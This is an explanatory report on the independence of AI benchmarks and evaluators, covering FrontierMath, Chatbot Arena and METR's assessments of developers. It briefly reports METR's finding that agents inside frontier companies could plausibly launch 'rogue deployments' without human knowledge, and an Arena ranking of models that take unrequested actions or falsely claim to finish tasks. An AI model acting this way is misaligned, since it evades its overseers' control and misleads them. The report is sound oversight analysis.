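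### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A specialist needs several hours to solve a typical problem and several days for the hardest. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check, often a single whole number. Epoch left nearly all of the problems unpublished because a model trained on the answers could repeat them without solving the problems.

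Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had set a record of about 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. OpenAI had run the test itself, on problems it already had.

Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper that day but didn't explain what OpenAI had received in return until January 2025, after contributors and outside researchers had complained. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had all the statements and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

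The contract also barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians didn't know who was paying, although Epoch admitted that the contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor. It also admitted that its communication "should have been more systematic and transparent". It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work, and to publish such agreements without waiting for questions.

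The crudest way for OpenAI to benefit from its access would have been to train a model on the solutions, which it had agreed not to do, but only verbally. It could also have run the problems on many experimental models and continued with whichever design scored best. This would have tailored its models to the benchmark without putting any answers in the training data. Google and Anthropic couldn't do the same, because they had to wait for Epoch to test their models.

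### What the held-out problems can show

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer objected that the planned held-out set was too weak because OpenAI would own all 50 problems and have their statements. Romer wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. With the statements, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. There is no evidence that it did so, but outsiders had to trust it not to.

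Epoch later withheld some problems from OpenAI entirely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, and solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20. Romer's objection therefore no longer applied to those 20, but it still applied to the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3.

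Epoch AI has published separate scores for the two groups of problems. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| OpenAI model and tier | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The held-out problems may be easier. On Tiers 1–3, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had seen. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. But Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so a gap there would have to be about 15 percentage points to reach the usual threshold for significance, and a real advantage of five or ten points could easily go undetected.

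Comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's on the same two groups would be more informative. If an Anthropic model also scored ten points lower on the held-out problems, the gap would probably mean that those problems are harder. If only OpenAI's models did, OpenAI's access would be the more likely explanation.

### Errors in the answer key

In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a higher final figure after human review, with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 12 are public.

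Secrecy had made the problems harder to memorise, but it had also hidden them from mathematicians who might have noticed the mistakes. OpenAI was the only outside organisation with most of the answers. It seems to have had some part in correcting the mistakes, since Epoch lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its projects with OpenAI.

All scores rose on the corrected version, but the ranking of models stayed much the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic's lead shows that any attempt by OpenAI to buy the top position failed, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's access to the benchmark raised its own models' scores a little.

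If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the old answer key, it was probably exposed to the key, since few people or programs would arrive at a particular wrong number independently. A shared error is weaker evidence when the problem invites an obvious mistake that both the author and the model could have made.

### Epoch's terms since then

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI discloses on the benchmark's main page. Epoch has also become quicker to disclose payments. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, its assessment of an xAI model, states near the top that Epoch was paid for the work and had full editorial control.

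Google DeepMind has shown that a developer can get a FrontierMath score without having a copy of the problems. Epoch's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a research system for mathematicians, and collected the answers themselves. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time. The blind procedure makes the score more trustworthy, but the comparison with other models is only rough because the system had no limit on computing, and Epoch normally sets one.

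In July 2026, Epoch launched a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key for a company to memorise. A program called a verifier checks each proposed solution, and Epoch retires a problem once somebody solves it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns this benchmark and sells access to the verifiers to anyone. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

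A company that buys access can check thousands of attempts on its own computers, while Epoch gives each model four tries per problem. This helps the company find a solution first and may help it train its models. But a correct solution is a mathematical discovery whoever finds it, so the advantage distorts the result much less than a leaked answer key would. The terms are also better than those of 2024, because a rival can buy the same access and readers could learn from the first day who had bought it.

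Epoch AI depends for money mainly on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, rather than on the AI companies it ranks. Its *Funders* page lists about $50 million in larger donations since 2022, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The page also names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations Epoch has worked with, but doesn't list how much any of them paid. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

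### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its organisers later traded as LMArena and then as Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in games.

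The method estimates each model's strength from whom it beats and how strong those opponents are. On Arena's scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where A and B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time, and a lead of 15 points means about 52%.

Visitors to Arena keep making up new requests, so nobody can memorise the answers. That protects Arena from the main danger FrontierMath faced. But a developer can still enter many versions of its model and learn from the requests what visitors like to ask.

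### Testing many variants and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena of favouring a few large developers. They combined records of two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Private models appear on the site under invented names, so they also collected 5,800 head-to-head comparisons in early 2025 and used the models' responses about their identity to work out who had made them.

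"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private model variants from Meta on Arena's main leaderboard in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, a small company called Reka had one, and university laboratories had none. Arena did not require developers to publish these variants' scores, so a developer could test several and release the one that did best.

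Publishing only the best score from several variants raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some will be too high and others too low by chance. Suppose that ten variants all have a true score of 1,200 and that each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly how far it typically misses. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,215.

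Each additional variant inflates the best score, but by less than the one before. With the same standard error, the best of two variants would score about 6 points too high, the best of 27 about 20, and the best of 50 about 22. Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them, a gap due only to chance. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap may partly reflect a difference in quality.

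LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the difference between the copies' scores was within the expected margin of error. That is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can hide the lower score still benefits from that error.

LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but elsewhere in their paper they put it at about 50 points from 20, and both figures cannot be right for one simulation. LMArena pointed out that the gain depended on how widely the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen themselves. It estimated a gain of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports that estimate. Against evenly matched opponents, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50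 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high.

LMArena also argued that the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. The speed depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from before the release. If it pools 3,000 of those biased votes with 3,000 new ones, half of the bias remains, and reducing it to a tenth of its original size would take 27,000 new votes. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias at once.

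Choosing among variants that really differ is harder to judge. LMArena considers it a service because the developer learns which version people prefer and releases that one. Singh and colleagues reply that it rewards pleasing Arena's visitors, which may not make the model more useful elsewhere. Both can be true of the same model, since a version that writes longer and friendlier answers might win more votes without getting more of its facts right.

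### Who received the data

Developers can improve their models using the requests that Arena's visitors write for free. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Large developers entered more models, and Arena showed some of those models far more often. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka.

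LMArena disputed the figures and put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. The gap is mostly a difference in definition. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covered only models whose makers had released other parts of the work, such as the code, as well as the weights. Adding the open-weight models brings their figure to 38.6%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often because visitors enjoyed the site more that way. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it gives the leaders more data to help them stay ahead.

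Singh and colleagues tested how much the data helped by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising Arena's share of the training material from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard, but it does suggest that a developer can train a model to do better on Arena-style tests without making it much better at anything else.

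Most of the critics had their own interest in the rankings because they worked for Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than competing models. They disclosed both facts in the paper. LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, and that every developer could ask for the same. Some of those nine models were the researchers' own experiments.

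### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, clearly adopts one of them.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which may withdraw a variant during the test |
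| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas; Arena may retire a model that is outdated, unavailable or worse value than others |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, but new and leading models may appear more often |
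| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The policy also contains safeguards beyond the researchers' five points. If a developer wants a score for a model it is about to release, it must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena removes the score if the released version is different. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or hide the result.

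LMArena now labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes. In 2025 it planned to apply that label only when a developer tested more than ten variants at once, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The present rule covers more models but includes no specific number of votes.

Arena's general rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, so the practice was less secret than OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath. But a reader of the leaderboard in 2025 could not tell whether a score was a developer's only attempt or the best of 27, and the current policy still doesn't require Arena to publish the number of variants tested. Publishing it would be easy and would let readers estimate how much of a narrow lead was probably luck, without requiring developers to reveal anything about the models they abandoned.

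### From university project to company

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its visitors' votes. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double the January valuation (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The investors included the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell, which both sell AI products.

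Arena can now earn money from the companies it ranks, as NSS Labs did when it sold private tests. It has less room to favour a customer than a credit rating agency, since the public casts the votes. But Arena decides which models visitors see, how to convert votes into scores and when a preliminary score becomes final. Small changes to any of these could move a model several places when scores are close. There is no evidence that Arena has favoured a customer in this way. Readers could better judge the risk if Arena published which developers buy its evaluations and how much of its income comes from its largest customers.

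Arena calls itself the "neutral third party" the world needs to check whether AI is safe in real use. In October it added an alignment ranking, which measures, for example, whether a model takes unrequested actions or falsely reports finishing a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). This ranking could matter more to regulators and large customers than one based on which answers people enjoy, so the case for disclosing who Arena's customers are is stronger here.

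### First Proof: a test the mathematicians ran themselves

First Proof, a benchmark of research problems in mathematics, kept the developers further away. In the first round, the organisers published the problems, let anybody try them for a week and then released the solutions. AI companies ran their systems privately, so outsiders could not tell how much human help a system had received.

For the second round, in spring 2026, the mathematicians picked problems with human proofs of up to eight pages and gave the AI systems 24 hours. They ran every query themselves, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Anonymous referees met in June to judge the answers, and the organisers published the results within a week.

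The organisers invited companies as well as academic teams, but of the four systems they tested, three came from universities and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, was a company's own product. The results are credible for the systems that took part, but a buyer can't use them to judge whether OpenAI's model is better at mathematics than Google's or Anthropic's. MITRE's evaluations had the same gap after Microsoft and others left.

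### Proposals for outside bodies to run the benchmarks

Most people see benchmark scores in a developer's announcement of a new model, and the developer has usually produced those scores itself. Companies also run the same benchmark differently. OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. A model that solved 80% of OpenAI's 477 could score from 76% to 81% on the full set, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

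Other settings matter as much. In an Epoch study described by The Decoder, the same model scored between 74% and 80% on a science test, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, switching only the software that gives the model its tools changed scores by up to 11%. These differences can arise without dishonesty, but a company that can choose the settings has a strong incentive to choose ones that raise its score.

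Under one proposal, outside bodies would run all the benchmarks that developers report when they release a model. The developer would submit a nearly final version at least a week before the launch. The outside body would test it with a standard set-up and publish the results on the day of release. If the developer preferred its own tools, the body could run the test both ways and report both scores. Ideally, the bodies would be non-profits funded by AI companies, governments and donors, with no funder so large that its withdrawal would force a body to close, and no AI company on the board.

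This would remove most of the differences in settings and, if the body kept the questions secret, end the advantage of holding them. Supporters cite the precedent of Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars in Europe since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings help sell cars. They complained at first that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

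But the proposal would still let the developer choose which benchmarks the body runs. A company could leave out those it expected to do badly on, and readers would see accurate scores from a biased selection. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics instead of checking an approach the company has selected, and the same rule would suit benchmarks. The body could run a fixed list of tests for every major release and print a blank where a developer refused one.

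A developer might also submit 27 versions and announce the score of only one. The body would have to publish every score or at least the number of attempts, which Arena has so far declined to do.

OpenAI's control over FrontierMath came from a contract, which gave it ownership of the problems and let it veto an announcement of its role. Keeping companies off the board would not have prevented this. A benchmark body would also need rules requiring its contracts to let it own its questions and name its funders from the start.

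The funding condition is the hardest to meet. Even Epoch, which many developers already use and pay, gets nearly all of its large donations from one source. If the four or five richest AI companies split the cost equally, each would still pay 25% or 20% of it, and losing one would leave a large shortfall. Governments could make up the difference, but the body would then risk the sudden funding shortages that CVE faced. Funding the body several years in advance would give it time to replace a funder who left over a bad score.

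Somebody would also have to check the benchmarks themselves, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit the quality of AI benchmarks, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch has the expertise, and it recently had to find and correct serious mistakes of its own. But it also produces benchmarks that compete for attention with the ones it would review, so people outside Epoch should review FrontierMath.

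## AI evaluators that depend on companies for access

Anyone can run a benchmark on a released model for the price of the queries. To find out whether an unreleased model is dangerous, or whether its developer is handling it safely, an evaluator needs material that only the developer has. It needs the developer's permission to get that material, and will need permission again for the next model. This dependence can make an evaluator cautious even if it never takes the developer's money.

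### What an evaluator has to ask for

An evaluator needs access to the model itself, preferably before release, while the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. Since launching GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in development.

The evaluator may also want a copy of the model with the safeguards turned off. If a chatbot refuses to write malware, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked on that request, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, evaluators doing cybersecurity research sometimes reduce or remove these safeguards.

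Other questions concern the company more than the model. Kalkar and colleagues say an evaluator may need training data, testing protocols, error data, logs and interviews with staff. A log might show that a monitoring system raised 40 alarms last month, but the evaluator would have to ask an engineer whether anyone had investigated them.

Evaluators also need time, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers setting extremely short deadlines. An evaluator with three days can run its tests but may not have time to repeat a surprising result to find out whether the fault lay in the model or the test. Kalkar and colleagues also quote a study prepared for a Virginia legislative commission. The study warned that an evaluation limited to what the developer chose to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

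### Dependence without a fee

NSS Labs could get CrowdStrike's product from a reseller after the two fell out, but an evaluator can get an unreleased AI model only from its developer. If the developer stops cooperating, the evaluator can't test the model, while the developer loses little more than a favourable paragraph in its launch announcement. Even an unpaid evaluator might therefore agree to study a narrower question, or accept a doubtful redaction, to protect its chance of access to the next model.

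Developers can also have good reasons to suspend outside access. In July 2026, Anthropic began to report incidents in cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. After the incidents, it temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It also briefly paused some of its own testing, so retaliation is an unlikely explanation. Outside tests have since resumed, but the evaluators had to wait until Anthropic was ready, and organisations that run high-risk tests had to accept new requirements.

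Google and AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, have tried a technical way to reduce how much each must share with the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" test of Google's Gemini, in which Google never saw the questions and AVERI never received the model's weights. The test relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

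The method AVERI used to test Google's Gemini kept both the questions and the model secret, as intended. This would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath, where OpenAI held most of the questions. But AVERI still needed Google's agreement to run the test and had to trust Google for part of the set-up. It gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, so the public didn't learn how Gemini had done.

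### METR's funders and free tokens

The best-documented unpaid evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It studies AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has worked on trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

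METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies (the developers of the most advanced models), which prevents staff from funding METR when their employer can't. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the UK government's AI Security Institute, several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office under contract. METR's list of supporters doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell whether it relies on one of them as heavily as Epoch AI relies on Coefficient Giving.

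METR accepts free tokens from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of a model, and a long test of an agent can use a great many. METR calls the free supply "significant" and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew its tokens, METR would have to pay more or do less research. Free tokens give a developer less influence than a fee would, because METR can't pay salaries with them, but they are still a benefit from a company under assessment. METR could make this influence easier to judge by publishing what the tokens would have cost.

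Developers also have to trust METR with secrets. METR (2026) sets out six levels of sensitivity for information about unreleased models, its relationships with laboratories and its funding. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. No developer would give METR access without such precautions, but they also mean that outsiders may not know an evaluation is taking place, and so may not notice if it ends without a report.

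### Who could stop or edit a report

METR's right to publish has varied from one piece of work to the next. Three examples from 2026 show the range.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot assessment of four developers, February–March | Leave silently before approving the use of its information; redact or anonymise non-public details; not block the report | Only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
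| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, published in October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic made none |
| Assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, published in November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information could appear in the joint public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, as a courtesy.

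METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the pilot, including the option to leave silently, and had made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim that is both shaky and marginal is normal editing. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a government or a large customer might want to know which of the four companies monitored its own agents most closely. Letting companies leave silently could have done even more harm. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked its private report, the public would have seen only the four that stayed, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena saw only the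 variant a developer chose to release.

METR still reached the uncomfortable conclusion that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down.

Anthropic had more formal power over the October review than over the pilot. The review covered misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they agreed to the work before Anthropic announced better access for evaluators. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic did not use its veto, and the reviewers say its feedback led to minor changes but did not change their conclusions.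 An unused veto can still influence an author who knows about it, so METR's disclosure of the veto was as useful as its assurance that Anthropic had not used it.

METR's dependence on Anthropic has not kept it from criticising the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument in an earlier report about the risks of automating AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to the use of a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report.

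### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR next assessed whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. Many people worry that each model could speed up work on the next until humans can no longer keep control.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

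METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that a program or a language model can grade, such as fixing code so that it passes a set of tests. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to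 benchmarks.

According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the researchers guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that growth in training compute did not explain it. They also understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

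Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to state its broadest conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

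Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the company has found a way to double its pace of research, explaining how could help its rivals and further speed up the race to build more powerful AI. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything informative about research speed, and the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. There is no evidence that it used the redactions to hide an unfavourable finding, but readers cannot tell which details were dangerous to publish and which were only commercially valuable.

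The loss matters more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed to some extent about what it showed. If a document gave a clear answer, a trusted reader could report it. Other experts reading these documents might have settled on 1.4 instead of 2, but none had the chance to read them.

Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers' safety was premature, because scientists had no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI and companies seldom made claims precise enough to check. Financial auditors can work in private partly because accounting rules already define terms such as revenue. AI evaluators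 are still working out what to measure, and they need criticism from people outside the evaluation.

Even so, the public learned something from the assessment that Anthropic had not disclosed. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that research was running at 1.97 times its earlier speed. The public statement was technically correct, but it would have been more informative to say that the factor was about two.

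METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. These are adverse findings about a company that controlled METR's access, so they count against the idea that Anthropic had captured its evaluator. They also show the value of that access, since comparing the two versions of the August report required seeing the private one.

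### Evaluators inside the company

While METR was still at work, the two best-known developers promised outsiders much deeper access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did, and compared it to placing government supervisors inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he also supported independent evaluators with that kind of access.

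Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which would publish its own results. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team had six members. Anthropic gave them company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors had. Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

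The lack of a veto is a clear improvement on the October review. But METR's November report had no reported veto either, and readers still did not see most of the best evidence. A company that can't block a report may still be able to remove the evidence that makes it persuasive.

Kalkar and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 13 October about another fight over what independent reviewers of AI companies may publish, and consider such tensions a threat to the evaluators' independence. They also object that Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" is vague. It leaves open who decides what is enough, and an evaluator that disagrees has nobody to appeal to. They propose an arbitration authority with binding powers to settle these disputes. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass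 an assessment by withholding records.

The case for working inside a company is that an evaluator can look for evidence the company did not think, or did not want, to offer. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from one internal report, so they could mainly judge whether its argument was coherent. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could check the figures behind the argument, ask an engineer what a chart left out, and look for the missing data. Anthropic gives a similar reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to study the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions.

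Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few people, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last point weakens Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. Anthropic invited METR and could decline to renew the invitation.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". At the time, it worked in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally consider an accountant conflicted if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, warn that evaluators and developers who share friends and ideas about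 AI may overlook the same risks, even if everyone is honest.

These ties don't show that METR has softened anything, and its criticisms in May and November suggest that it is willing to annoy its hosts. The concern about shared ideas is harder to answer, because a report can be severe about the risks that both sides take seriously and still omit other risks. Replacing METR's staff with complete outsiders would be difficult while so few people know how to do the work. It would be easier to add a second team with a different background, which could review the first team's judgement.

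Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on evaluations, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kalkar and colleagues say the partnership with Accenture is meant to create a full-service evaluation practice. They cite it and OpenAI's external testing as examples of developers commissioning and paying for evaluations.

A paid evaluator has more to lose than METR does. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, the non-profit would lose access and free tokens but could still pay its staff from donations. A paid evaluator would lose its fee as well. A consultancy may also hope to sell the developer other services, which Dave and colleagues identified as a further conflict. But a large consultancy has many other clients and could survive losing one, while a small evaluator that works mostly for two or three developers might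 not.

Some evaluators have written rules for managing such pressures. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the organisation's conflict-of-interest policy and says that AI evaluation should model itself on larger, well-established industries. The choice of industry matters, because credit rating agencies were well established before the 2008 financial crisis and still gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid them.

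Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, apart from the tokens. It is more doubtful that a team working at the company's desks and on its hardware is operationally independent, and any evaluator that accepts employee-like access will have the same difficulty. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found that doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science persisted as both companies expanded their use of outside evaluators.

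### Government evaluators and the White House

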